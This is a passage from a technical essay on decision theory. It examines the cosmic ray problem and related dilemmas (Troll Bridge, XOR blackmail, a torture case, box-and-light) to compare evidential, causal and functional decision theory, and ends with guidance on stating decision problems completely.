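The order of events matters if she updates her estimate after every round. If she explores and takes the $100 before any ray strikes, she records a gain of $100 and switches at once. If a ray strikes first, she records a loss of $900 and needs ten trials without a ray before her average for the $100 exceeds $1.

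Exploration doesn't help if it triggers a check-up itself. Suppose the hospital charges Eve whenever she takes something other than what her reasoning favoured. She is then billed $1,000 every time she takes the $100, so its average value is −$900 however often she explores. Exploring on these terms has the same effect as adding more cosmic rays, and it can make an agent who is less sure of herself refuse the $100 when she would otherwise have taken it. Suppose an agent gives a 5% chance to her reasoning settling on the $100, with ε at 0.001. Without exploration, she values the $100 at about $81 and takes it. If she also overrides her reasoning at random in 1% of rounds, the value falls to about −$75 and she takes the $1.

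Troll Bridge, described in *Musings on Exploration*, is a similar problem. An agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing, but if it crosses because of its exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that crosses only when exploring learns that crossing is worth 0 and stays where it is. *Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair, because a similar troll could defeat most known methods of exploring and because it takes away the agent's ability to run randomised trials, which are very useful for learning what causes what. The original cosmic ray problem isn't unfair in this way, because its hospital doesn't punish exploration.

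### Objections to exploring

The same author has other reasons for rejecting forced exploration. Some actions can't be undone, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that explores forever in a world with such traps is sure to meet catastrophe. The author thinks an agent should explore only if it expects the value of the information to outweigh the downsides of the trial, and expects that an agent with forced exploration would remove that feature from its own program.

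That policy would leave Eve in the trap. If she is already certain that she will choose the $1 when she rates her acts, she expects to take the $100 only if a ray makes her. Trying the $100 then seems to cost her $901 and teach her nothing new. Forced exploration helps because it happens whether or not EDT recommends it. The author admits that AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, can fail in a comparable way. If its initial beliefs make it probable enough that any departure from a fixed series of actions leads to hell, it never departs and so never finds out whether those beliefs are true.

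One commenter replied that a logical inductor learns mostly from exploration by similar but simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one of size 10^999 facing the 5-and-10 problem and see what happened when it took the $10. This would spare Eve the risk, but it would correct her estimate only if the simulated agents explored more than about nine times as often as rays struck them.

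Exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action taken unpredictably may have different results from the same action taken regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. A random theft might go unpunished as a one-off anomaly, but she wouldn't get the job if she were consistently willing to steal. This doesn't affect the cosmic ray problem, where nobody predicts the agent and a $100 bill is worth the same whether the agent takes it at random or on purpose.

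A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post about a test environment for decision theories, called exploration "a hack" and thought a good theory should need only the natural uncertainty of an agent who hasn't finished thinking. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, that uncertainty is enough if Eve starts out undecided, but not if she is already sure she will take the $1.

### Conditional oracles

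Taylor's repair, which doesn't require the agent to explore, relies on the bad equilibrium in the 5-and-10 problem being "extremely unstable". An agent certain of taking the $5 can believe anything about what would happen if it took the $10. But if it gives taking the $10 any positive probability, its estimate for that option is exactly right, because taking the $10 always results in having $10. Taylor therefore asks what an agent would believe if it were always slightly unsure which option it would take, and then takes the limit as that uncertainty shrinks to zero.

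Taylor's post uses a finite set of programs that return 0 or 1 and can consult a black box called a *conditional oracle*. Given four of the programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, the oracle compares the probability that m₁ returns 1 given that n₁ does with the probability that m₂ returns 1 given that n₂ does, and reports which is higher. The agent, which is one of the programs, uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to win if it takes the $10 or if it takes the $5, and acts on the answer.

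The oracle's answers affect what the agent does, which in turn affects which answers are correct. Taylor therefore looks for a probability distribution over oracles that is accurate about itself.

- A distribution is *fully mixed* if every possible oracle has some probability.
- A distribution Q *weakly leads to* a distribution Q′ if the oracles in Q′ correctly answer questions about Q. The correct answer is "m₁" when P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) · P(n₂ = 1) is greater than P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) · P(n₁ = 1), with the probabilities taken from Q. If n₁ never returns 1, both sides are zero and any answer is allowed.
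- Q *leads to* Q′ if fully mixed distributions that get closer and closer to Q weakly lead to distributions that get closer and closer to Q′. (Taylor also allows mixtures of the distributions Q′ reached in this way.)
- A distribution is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

Weak leading isn't enough because it permits arbitrary answers about actions with probability zero. The limit removes this arbitrariness. Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists, using Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees that certain mappings have a point that maps to itself.

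Taylor then proves that in the 5-and-10 problem, the agent takes the $10 under every reflective distribution. Taking the $10 counts as winning and taking the $5 as losing. In a fully mixed distribution, some oracles favour the $10 and others the $5, so the agent takes each with positive probability. Both conditional probabilities of winning are therefore defined, and they are 1 given the $10 and 0 given the $5. Every correct oracle must then favour the $10, and this remains true in the limit.

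Taylor compares the result to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a game theory concept that keeps only the equilibria that still make sense when players make very rare mistakes. The method has a flaw when a decision has several stages. In a comment, Taylor describes two linked agents. The first chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing control to the second, who chooses between payoffs of ½ and 1. A threat with probability zero can keep them stuck with the second agent always choosing ½, because in nearby distributions the first is more likely to choose 0 when the second chooses 1.

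### The oracle and the cosmic ray

Taylor's post doesn't discuss cosmic rays, but we can apply its definitions to them with two adjustments. Since the programs return only 0 or 1, we must turn the payoffs into chances of winning. Adding $999 to each payoff and dividing by 1,099 makes the best outcome a certain win and the worst a certain loss, and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The programs must also share one random draw for the ray, so that the act and the bill depend on the same strike. Taylor's existence proof still works, because the probabilities in the definitions depend on the oracle distribution as before.

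Suppose that Eve's option is the act, A, and that she asks the oracle to compare her chance of winning given each sum. Let q be the probability that the oracle's answer makes her decide on the $100, and keep ε at 0.001. Take a series of fully mixed distributions in which q starts at 0.005 and shrinks towards zero. Since q is always below the switching point of about 0.009, the correct answer is always that the $1 is better, and each distribution leads to one in which she is certain to decide on the $1. The series approaches that same distribution, which therefore leads to itself and is reflective, so Eve's belief that she will decide on the $1 passes Taylor's test.

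Certainty about the $100 passes too, by a similar argument. A value of q exactly at the switching point also passes, where the two acts tie and the oracle may give either answer.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the slightest doubt corrects the agent's mistake. Here Eve's doubt, q, has to be more than about nine times the chance of a strike, ε, and Taylor's limit sends q to zero while ε stays fixed. If ε shrank too, and always stayed below about a ninth of q, the $100 would look better at every step. The method's answer therefore depends on which of the two tiny probabilities we send to zero faster. The definitions keep ε fixed, which produces the trap, because the ray is part of the problem and the doubt is only a device for evaluating it. The limit isn't needed for option A, the $100, because a ray gives it a positive probability even when q is zero.

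The limit does help if Eve's option is the decision, D. For every q above zero, deciding on the $100 is worth $98.90 and deciding on the $1 is worth $0.10. Every fully mixed distribution therefore leads to one in which she decides on the $100, and this is the only reflective result. The limit also gives deciding on the $100 a value of $98.90 when Eve is certain she will decide on the $1, a case in which that value would otherwise be undefined.

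### Estimating what almost never happens

A real agent has no perfect oracle, so it must estimate its probabilities. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem showing that estimates conditional on an event get worse as the event gets rarer. The agent divides by the event's probability, and dividing by a smaller number magnifies any error more. Suppose ε and q are both one in a million. The chance that Eve takes the $100 is then about two in a million, and the chance that she takes it because of a ray is about one in a million. If she overestimates the second chance by one in a million, her estimate of the chance of a strike given that she takes the $100 rises from one half to 1, and the value she assigns to taking it falls from −$400 to −$900.

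Rating the decision doesn't protect her from such errors. In the exact calculation q cancels, but an agent that estimates each probability separately still has to divide by q. With the same figures, the chance that she decides on the $100 and a ray strikes is one in a trillion. If she estimates it at one in ten million, she will think that a decision for the $100 has a 10% chance of being reversed. She will then value that decision at about −$10 and decide on the $1.

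*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* warns that a logical inductor's conditional estimates may be nonsensical for an action that the agent almost certainly won't take, and that a wealthy trader can manipulate them with conditional bets. Taylor lists combining conditional oracles with logical inductors as an open question.

In a later online discussion, a critic applied the problem to himself. If he conditions on taking some unexpected action one second from now, he said, he will mostly be conditioning on things like cosmic rays. Taylor pointed him to conditional oracles as a possible solution. The critic replied that they seemed to assume an agent that knows its own source code, which people don't. Taylor agreed that the method doesn't address his problem and that it is unclear how a human could apply EDT, but thought people could still learn from studying abstract agents.

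## Whether the dilemma counts against evidential decision theory

An agent can do badly for reasons unrelated to her decision theory, such as false beliefs or a rigged game. Yudkowsky and Soares think that neither explains why Eve takes the $1, and that EDT itself is at fault. Whether they are right depends largely on how we assess the belief she starts with.

### The charge

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the mistake to what Eve can suppose. EDT agents, they write, "condition, they don't counterfact". When Eve supposes that she takes the $100, she also supposes whatever usually goes with taking it, including the ray. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

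1. EDT rates an act by conditioning on it, which preserves every correlation between the act and the rest of the world.
2. Eve correctly believes that she takes the $100 only when a ray strikes her.
3. Nothing sustains this correlation except her own practice of deciding on the $1. If she decided on the $100, she would break it.
4. EDT gives her no way to take this into account, so she decides on the $1 and her belief remains correct.
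5. An accurate belief can therefore keep an EDT agent earning about ten cents a round when she could earn about $98.90 (with ε at 0.001).
6. A correct theory of rational choice would not do this, so EDT is not correct.

They make the opposite complaint about CDT, which ignores some correlations that do have a real basis, such as the one between an agent's choice and a reliable prediction of it.

If Eve rates the act and is certain she will decide on the $1, the calculations above support the argument up to line 5. Line 6 needs a standard for when low earnings count against a theory.

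### Whether the problem is fair

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. One of their unfair problems is a game that punishes everyone who takes the $100 in the cosmic ray problem. CDT agents would lose that game, but only because of what they do in the cosmic ray problem.

By this standard, the smoking lesion problem is unfair to EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. The cancer strikes 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. If Eve believes that exactly the people with the lesion smoke, refraining is worth $990,000 to her and smoking is worth $11,000, so she refrains. As we saw, that belief would be false if everyone around her followed EDT. They would have to choose by some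 other method, without her knowing it, for the belief to be accurate. She would also have to be unaware of her own desires, since the lesion works by making people love smoking.

In the cosmic ray problem, Eve's belief is accurate, and nobody rewards or punishes her for her theory. Schwarz doubts that this standard of fairness is neutral, because it is unclear what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Defenders of CDT can object that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome depends on what is already in a box that the agent can't affect. Schwarz thinks that FDT does best in fair problems only if "depends" is read in a way tailored to FDT. This is a good objection to the general comparison of the theories, but it doesn't justify Eve's choice. Strikes are independent of her decision both causally and evidentially, so deciding on the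 $100 earns more on either reading.

The dilemma also meets a standard set by Wells, a critic of EDT who defends CDT. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells argues that wealth is a sign of rationality only among agents who had the same opportunities. Suppose an observer puts $1,000,000 in a box for people with blue eyes and nothing in it for anyone else. If blue-eyed people foolishly leave another $1,000 behind, they still end up richer than green-eyed people who take it. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is unequal in the same way, but the cosmic ray problem gives Eve and Carl equal opportunities, because rays strike them equally often and both choose between the same two sums.

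The case weakens at the requirement of accurate beliefs. Eve's belief that she will decide on the $1 is accurate, but the opposite belief would be too if she held it, and the story doesn't specify which she starts with. If she starts out certain that she will decide on the $100, she earns as much as Carl.

It is also hard to compare Eve with Carl on equal terms. If Carl starts out certain that he will take the $1, he takes the $100 anyway, so his belief is false. Eve can earn less than Carl while both have accurate beliefs only if she expects to take the $1 and he expects to take the $100. If they share a belief that is accurate for both, they must both expect to take the $100, and then they earn the same.

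Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an agent's theory helps to determine which beliefs about her choice are accurate, and that this is part of how well the theory serves her. Only the profitable belief can be accurate under CDT, while an unprofitable belief can also be accurate under EDT when the agent rates her act. The theories do differ here, but by less than the claim that EDT agents take the $1 implies.

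### Whether to blame the belief

Many evidentialists would say that the fault lies in Eve's starting belief and that EDT merely acts on it. A commenter replying to Diffractor likewise blamed the agent's model of the world, but added that EDT "introduces this loopiness into the world model's job". If Eve is certain she will take either one of the sums, she will take it, so knowing that she follows EDT doesn't tell her which belief to adopt.

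The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977 that an EDT agent with extreme enough beliefs about her own choice can end up doing anything, whatever else she knows. In most problems, this requires complete certainty. Schwarz objects that even certainty shouldn't matter. He suspects the argument treats an undefined value as lower than any number, and he sees no reason to accept that. So without a cosmic ray, an evidentialist could say that EDT gives Eve no advice. The ray rules out this reply because −$900 is a definite value. It also widens the range of harmful beliefs from q = 0 alone to every q below about 9.1ε.

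Yudkowsky and Soares answer those who blame the agent's starting belief with an argument they credit to James Joyce. If EDT agents do well only when we work out the best action ourselves and "indoctrinate the agent into believing she'll choose that", then EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice. Their example is a blackmail problem in which Eve needs to be certain she will choose correctly. The argument is weaker in the cosmic ray problem, where the agent takes the $100 unless she is nearly certain she will take the $1, so nobody has to persuade her that she will choose well.

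Schwarz suggests that comparisons of this kind are really about which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximise its lifetime earnings. An engineer who gave Eve EDT would also have to give her a starting value for q, and 0.5 would do. With CDT, the engineer could leave q to chance. This favours CDT only slightly, because almost any starting value works for EDT too.

CDT's advice can also depend on what an agent expects to do. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem in which Death predicts which of two cities an agent will be in, CDT tells Carl to flee if he expects to stay, and to stay if he expects to flee. His choice depends on his expectations as much as Eve's does, but in the opposite way, so he can't remain certain of either city as she can settle on either belief. An evidentialist can fairly say that dependence on self-belief is no objection to EDT alone.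 But CDT doesn't have this difficulty in the cosmic ray problem, and it gets the better answer there.

Evidentialists can also say that the critics have misdescribed Eve's options, and that she should rate her decision instead of the act. As we saw, this gives the right answer at every q above zero. Critics can reply that EDT, as they define it, conditions on the act, but that reply by itself only concerns which theory should be called EDT. A better test of the evidentialists' defense is whether redescribing the options also helps in other problems where EDT seems to go wrong.

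### The XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares follow the cosmic ray problem with one in which it doesn't help. A woman hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. (XOR is the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is.)

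| Termites | What she does if she gets the letter | Does the letter come? | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Pays | Yes | $1,000 |
| No | Refuses | No | $0 |
| Yes | Pays | No | $1,000,000 |
| Yes | Refuses | Yes | $1,000,000 |

Once she has the letter, only the top and bottom rows are possible. Conditional on paying, she has no termites and loses $1,000, while conditional on refusing, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays, even though paying doesn't affect whether she has termites.

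Her expectations about her own choice hardly matter. Let r be her probability, before the letter comes, of paying if it does, and let p be the chance of termites. When the letter arrives, the chance that she has termites becomes

P(termites | letter) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

The chance of termites given the letter alone depends on r, so an agent who expects to refuse will be more worried when she opens the envelope. But her choice depends on the chance of termites given the letter *and* her act, which is 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses, for every r strictly between 0 and 1. If r is 1, she pays because she can't assess refusing. She keeps her money only if r is 0, because then she can't assess paying. A little doubt is therefore enough to make her pay, whereas in the cosmic ray problem it is enough to free Eve.

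Over many rumours, we can compare a woman who always pays with one who always refuses. Termites infest their houses equally often. The payer gets the letter whenever she has no termites, which has probability 1 − p, and loses $1,000 each time. The refuser gets it only when she has termites and never pays. Their expected losses are

Payer: 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Refuser: 1,000,000p

so being a payer costs $1,000(1 − p) per rumour. The rarer termites are, the more it costs.

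The original version, by Soares and Fallenstein, used larger sums. A trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict the program asks it for $100 million on the same terms. A program that pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that a researcher who knows the program follows EDT can extract the money whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always. In the cosmic ray problem, by contrast, nobody else profits from Eve's mistake.

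Redescribing the option as a decision changes nothing here, because no ray comes between deciding and paying. But suppose Eve chooses a rule before any letter arrives, and the rule fixes what she will do if one does. Her choice of rule is no evidence about termites, so the chance of termites given either rule is p, and

EU(rule: pay) = −1,000,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

EU(rule: refuse) = −1,000,000p

EDT now recommends refusing, but only if Eve rates the rules without using the fact that the letter has come. If she uses that fact and conditions on having the rule "pay", she still concludes that she has no termites, so she prefers that rule.

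EDT's verdict therefore depends on the encoding in both problems, but the evidentialist has to give up more in the blackmail problem. There, the woman has read the letter but must choose as if she hadn't, whereas Eve in the cosmic ray problem can use everything she knows and need only evaluate her decision instead of her act. The blackmail problem is more damaging for anyone who thinks an agent should condition on all her evidence.

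### Two further counterexamples

Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the blackmail problem counts against EDT, but they wanted a case without an exotic predictor. In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, they show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. After tails, the light is red with probability 90% and otherwise green. After heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is also red. John now sees a red light, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red.

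Paying can't affect the coin, but it changes how often John sees red, and so what he can infer from a red light. Isaacs and Levinstein use a second coin to make one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so that their calculation doesn't depend on a dispute about how to learn from repeated experiences. Suppose John's light is dim, and imagine 1,000 prisoners whose coin landed tails and 1,000 whose coin landed heads.

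- If all of them pay when they see red, 900 of the tails group see red in both rounds and so see a dim red light. Another 90 see green and then red, and for 45 of them the red light is the dim one. That makes 945. In the heads group, the figures are 100 and 45, or 145 in all. The chance of torture given a dim red light is 945/1,090, or about 86.7%.
- If none of them pay, 900 of the tails group and 100 of the heads group see a dim red light, and the chance of torture is 90%.

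EDT therefore tells John to pay if avoiding torture matters enough to him. But payers and non-payers face torture equally often. Paying only makes bad news more frequent, so each piece of it is less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to send you false warnings as well as real ones.

The result depends on John's belief that he would choose the same way in both rounds, but not on how likely he thinks he is to pay, as long as he doesn't rule out either choice. Paying now can't change the light he is looking at, so it is good news only as a sign that he paid earlier. Isaacs and Levinstein say he needn't be completely certain that his choices would match. Unlike Eve's belief, John's doesn't favour either option, and it would be accurate whichever he chose. Here too, EDT gives the sensible answer if he picks a rule before seeing any light, since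 the chance of torture is 50% under either rule and he keeps his dollar by refusing to pay.

Wells presents a case in which EDT agents lose money although a fair coin determines everyone's opportunities. A box contains a $6,000 cheque if the coin landed heads and a $4,000 invoice if it landed tails. The agent has to take the box, either for free or for $3,000 with no added benefit. A reliable predictor has predicted whether she will pay for it. The predictor turned a light on if the box holds the cheque and the prediction was "free", and off if it holds the invoice and the prediction was "pay". Otherwise, the predictor set the light by a second coin toss. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

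If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, an agent who pays for the box can be sure it holds the cheque, so she expects to gain $3,000. If she takes it for free, the chance of a cheque is two thirds and she expects to gain about $2,667. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by taking the box for free. Under EDT, she therefore pays in both cases. Before she looks at the light, though, she expects to lose $2,000 by paying and to gain $1,000 by taking the box for free. She can foresee that she will pay once she looks, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent doesn't spend the $2,000, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

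In this case, the agent's belief about herself is a forecast of a later choice. She works out from her decision theory and the set-up that she would pay for the box if she looked, so she needs no unexplained starting belief like Eve's.

Arif Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells hasn't described a single decision problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents. Ahmed finds four possible problems in the example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well in each. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that the two agents expect different things of themselves, so they don't face the same problem. If that rules out Wells's comparison, it also rules out comparing an Eve who expects the $1 with a Carl who expects the $100. Isaacs and Levinstein's own case avoids the objection, because a CDT prisoner can share all of John's beliefs and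 still keep his dollar.

An evidentialist might also answer Wells that the agent would do well if she could bind herself in advance not to pay for the box. Wells replies that an agent who can't bind herself faces a different problem, and that one bad verdict is enough to refute a theory. The lack of this ability also can't explain why EDT agents end up poorer, since the CDT agents lack it too. The reply works against anyone who defends EDT in the blackmail problem by appealing to a rule chosen beforehand. It is weaker in the cosmic ray problem, where Eve can evaluate her decision at the moment of choice.

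| Problem | What EDT recommends | Does it depend on how likely she thinks each option is? | If she picks a rule in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic ray, rating the act | The $1 if q is below about 9.1ε, otherwise the $100 | Yes | The $100 |
| XOR blackmail | Paying $1,000 | Only if she is certain | Refusing |
| Torture | Paying $1 | Only if he is certain | Keeping the dollar |
| Box and light | Paying $2,000 not to look | Only if she is certain | Taking the box for free and paying nothing |

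The cosmic ray problem has the simplest story of the four, but it is the weakest evidence against EDT because it is the only one in which an undecided EDT agent chooses well.

### The ray in arguments against causal decision theory

Cosmic rays also appear in a debate over objections to CDT. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe two scenarios in which an agent who follows CDT voluntarily loses money. In the first, the agent makes a single choice that loses money in expectation. The second is a Dutch book, a series of bets that the agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

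Demski gave a related argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the post to which Diffractor was responding. It relies on the difference between the probabilities a CDT agent uses while choosing and those it uses afterwards. Suppose the agent is choosing which city to be in when Death comes. While choosing, it treats Death's location as independent of its own and gives itself a 50% chance of survival, so it pays 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. Once it has acted, it knows that Death will find it, so it accepts 0.5 in exchange for paying back 3 if it survives. The two payouts of 3 cancel, so the agent loses 0.5 whether or not it survives. Demski concluded that causal and conditional expectations ought to agree.

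Diffractor offered the choice between a left and a right path as a counterexample, because the agent in that problem almost never goes right unless a cosmic ray hits it. A large bet on going right changes which path is best, so Demski tried smaller bets, with a one-in-a-million chance of a ray.

In the first attempt, the agent starts by agreeing to lose 0.01 if it goes right and to receive 0.02 if it goes right because of a ray. While choosing, it can collect 0.001 for going right in exchange for agreeing to give back 0.02 if there is a ray. Supposing it goes right, a CDT agent thinks a ray is very unlikely and finds the second deal attractive, whereas an EDT agent thinks a ray is almost certain and declines. These bets separate the theories, but the CDT agent loses only when it goes right, which it almost never does, and Demski wanted it to lose in every case.

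The second attempt achieves this. Before choosing, the agent pays one millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 units if a ray makes it go right. While choosing, it can sell the bet back for a tenth of a millionth. A CDT agent that sets its act to "left" sees no way the bet could pay out, so it sells and loses nine tenths of a millionth whatever happens.

In this version, however, an EDT agent also takes a guaranteed loss if it evaluates its act. Conditional on going left, the chance that a ray has sent it right is zero, so it too sells the bet. An agent that evaluates its *decision* refuses to sell, whichever theory it follows. If it decides to go left, a ray may still send it right, so the bet is worth about two millionths, twenty times the buyer's offer. The guaranteed loss comes from treating the act as the option, which also causes Eve's problem.

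Demski acknowledges in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that the argument has little force when an action is very improbable. If the gap between the two expectations stays the same, the possible loss shrinks with the action's probability, reaching zero when the probability is zero. Eve's probability of taking the $100 is close to zero, so betting arguments give her little reason to value that action one way rather than another.

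In the later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski still holds that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, but finds that EDT agents do "silly things" in the Troll Bridge problem. The post proposes that agents compute the two separately, so that they match in real situations but can differ in some hypothetical ones. This wouldn't be enough to make Eve choose the $100 if she is certain she will take the $1 and evaluates her act. Rays do sometimes make her take the $100, so that situation is real and the two expectations would still match.

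## How to state a decision problem completely

The cosmic ray dilemma consists of three sentences and a question, and EDT's answer depends on details that those sentences leave out. Other well-known dilemmas have gaps too. In one, a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers an agent a lift out of the desert, but only if the agent will pay her in the city. The story doesn't give the probability that the driver would also pick up an agent who falsely says he won't pay, so shminux had to choose between 0% and 99% when working through the case. Yudkowsky and Soares had to add two utility functions to write out the smoking lesion problem in full, one for people with the lesion, who enjoy smoking, and one for people without it, for whom smoking is worth −$1.

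### A procedure

An author can close gaps like these by working through seven steps. The examples come from the default version of the cosmic ray problem.

1. Name the variables and the payoffs. Here they are the decision D, the act A and the strike R, and the agent gets A − K·R dollars.
2. Say which event is the option. It could be D, A, or C, the conclusion that the agent is aware of reaching.
3. Say where chance enters and what it depends on. The ray comes between D and A, and it reverses either decision with probability ε.
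4. Give the joint probabilities, including those of the agent's own choice. Since strikes are independent of the decision, ε and q are enough.
5. Say what the agent knows when she chooses and what she will learn later. She knows the payoffs, ε and q, but not R, and she always notices a strike afterwards.
6. Say what happens if an option has probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares leave it out of the comparison.
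7. Change each item in turn, keep the others fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

Writers can easily leave out the agent's probability for her own choice, because some formats have no place for it. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that influence diagrams, a common way of drawing decision problems, leave it blank. MacDermott et al. fill it in because EDT and CDT disagree about how to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares's table for Newcomb's problem has question marks in place of these probabilities. That does no harm in Newcomb's problem, but it would in the cosmic ray problem.

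What the agent knows when she chooses can matter just as much. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes a woman who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers, so contamination at one is not evidence of contamination at the other. But if she gets food poisoning and then learns that lunch was safe, she should become more suspicious of dinner. Two independent causes can become correlated once someone knows that their common effect has occurred. In the cosmic ray problem, the act is a common effect of the decision and the ray strike. Once Eve supposes that she has taken the $100, what she decided and whether a ray struck are no longer independent, because if she decided on the $1, a ray must have struck.

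Rating the decision therefore protects her only if she doesn't know her act in advance. Suppose a reliable oracle tells her that she will take the $1. Deciding on the $1 then means that no ray strikes, and is worth $1. Deciding on the $100 means that a ray strikes, and is worth −$999. Under EDT, she should now decide on the $1 for any q strictly between 0 and 1. Stern calls a choice exotic when the agent has evidence about its outcome, and argues that exotic choices are also a problem for existing versions of CDT that treat options as interventions.

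An author can also stipulate too much. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. Suppose the predictor puts the million in its box exactly when it predicts that she will take one box. An agent who takes one box only when the million is missing makes every prediction wrong, so the author can't also stipulate that the predictor is accurate. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she would do in response to each thing she might see.

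The claim that Eve takes the $100 only when a ray strikes holds only at q = 0. The author should therefore state it as one of Eve's beliefs, and has to check it against the decision that Eve's theory then recommends.

Different rules for options with probability zero can also lead to different answers. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, and accept that the model will then differ from the agent's actual policy, which is deterministic. If Eve rates her decisions and is certain she will decide on the $1, then she does so under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule. Everitt and colleagues' rule doesn't allow her to be certain, so she decides on the $100.

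### The verdicts

The table below applies the last step of the procedure to the cosmic ray problem. Unless otherwise stated, strikes are rare, independent of the decision, and always noticed; the check-up costs $1,000; and q lies strictly between 0 and 1. EDT and CDT rate the option named in each row, while FDT always intervenes on the output of the agent's procedure.

| Encoding | EDT | CDT | FDT |
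|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 if q is below about 9.1ε, otherwise $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Option A; the check-up costs less than $99 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Option A; she notices fewer than 9.9% of strikes | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Option A; rays reverse only decisions for $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Option A; the bill is due whenever act and decision differ | $1 if q is below about 9.1ε, otherwise $100 | $1 if q is below about 0.45, otherwise $100 | $100 |
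| Option C; the ray hits her reasoning | $1 if q is below about 9.1ε, otherwise $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Option D | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Option D; q = 0 | $1, because she can't rate the $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Option D; rays reverse more than half of all decisions | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Option D; deciding on $100 causes a 20% risk of a strike, deciding on $1 none | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Option D; the same strike rates, but a common cause explains them | $1 | $100 | $100 |
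| A rule chosen in advance | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Some changes matter only in combination. A cheaper check-up, for example, can change Eve's choice only if she rates her act.

### What each format requires

A payoff table is the least demanding format. Its author lists the options, the states of the world and the payoff for each combination, but doesn't need to give probabilities. The author does have to settle whether the options are acts or decisions, because the payoffs depend on it. If they are acts, taking the $100 pays $99 more than taking the $1 whether or not a ray strikes ($100 against $1 without a strike, and −$900 against −$999 with one). If they are decisions, deciding to take the $100 pays $99 more without a strike and $99 less with one.

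Everitt and colleagues note that Leonard Savage's classical decision theory assumes the probability of each outcome under each action is given. Someone writing a problem can use P(outcome | a) or P(outcome | do(a)) for these probabilities, but that choice already decides between EDT and CDT.

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values, so its author can't leave out q. EDT needs only this distribution. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities by recording what similar agents do and earn when they face the same problem. But a joint distribution doesn't give the direction of causation. The two encodings with a 20% strike rate can have identical probabilities, yet CDT gives opposite answers to them.

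A causal graph supplies the direction of causation. To find the probabilities that CDT needs, MacDermott and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns actions to similar agents. In the cosmic ray problem, the experimenter would still have to choose whether to assign the sum each agent takes, by guiding their hand, or the sum they decide on, which a ray could then change. With ε at 0.001, the $100 would come out ahead by $99.00 in the first trial and by $98.80 in the second. If she instead only observed a population of agents who were all certain of deciding on the $1, those who took the $100 would lose $900 on average.

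Soares and Fallenstein explain why the graph doesn't determine which node is the action. CDT needs a single action node, but in an accurate description the action arises from many transistors or neurons, and the modeller has to choose which of them to group into that node. This grouping can omit important details. For example, if an agent can overheat and some actions take more computation than others, a graph without the transistors may leave out the risk of overheating. In the cosmic ray problem, a single action node would hide where the ray strikes, and therefore the difference between D, C and A.

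After choosing a node, the modeller must still say what an intervention on it would change. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two ways to intervene on the agent's policy. An experimenter could alter the compiled program in one machine, which leaves the twin's policy unchanged, or alter how the shared source code compiles everywhere, which changes both policies. An agent using FDT needs to know the effects of the second intervention, but MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could discover them. The cosmic ray problem contains no copies of the agent, so the two interventions have the same effect there.

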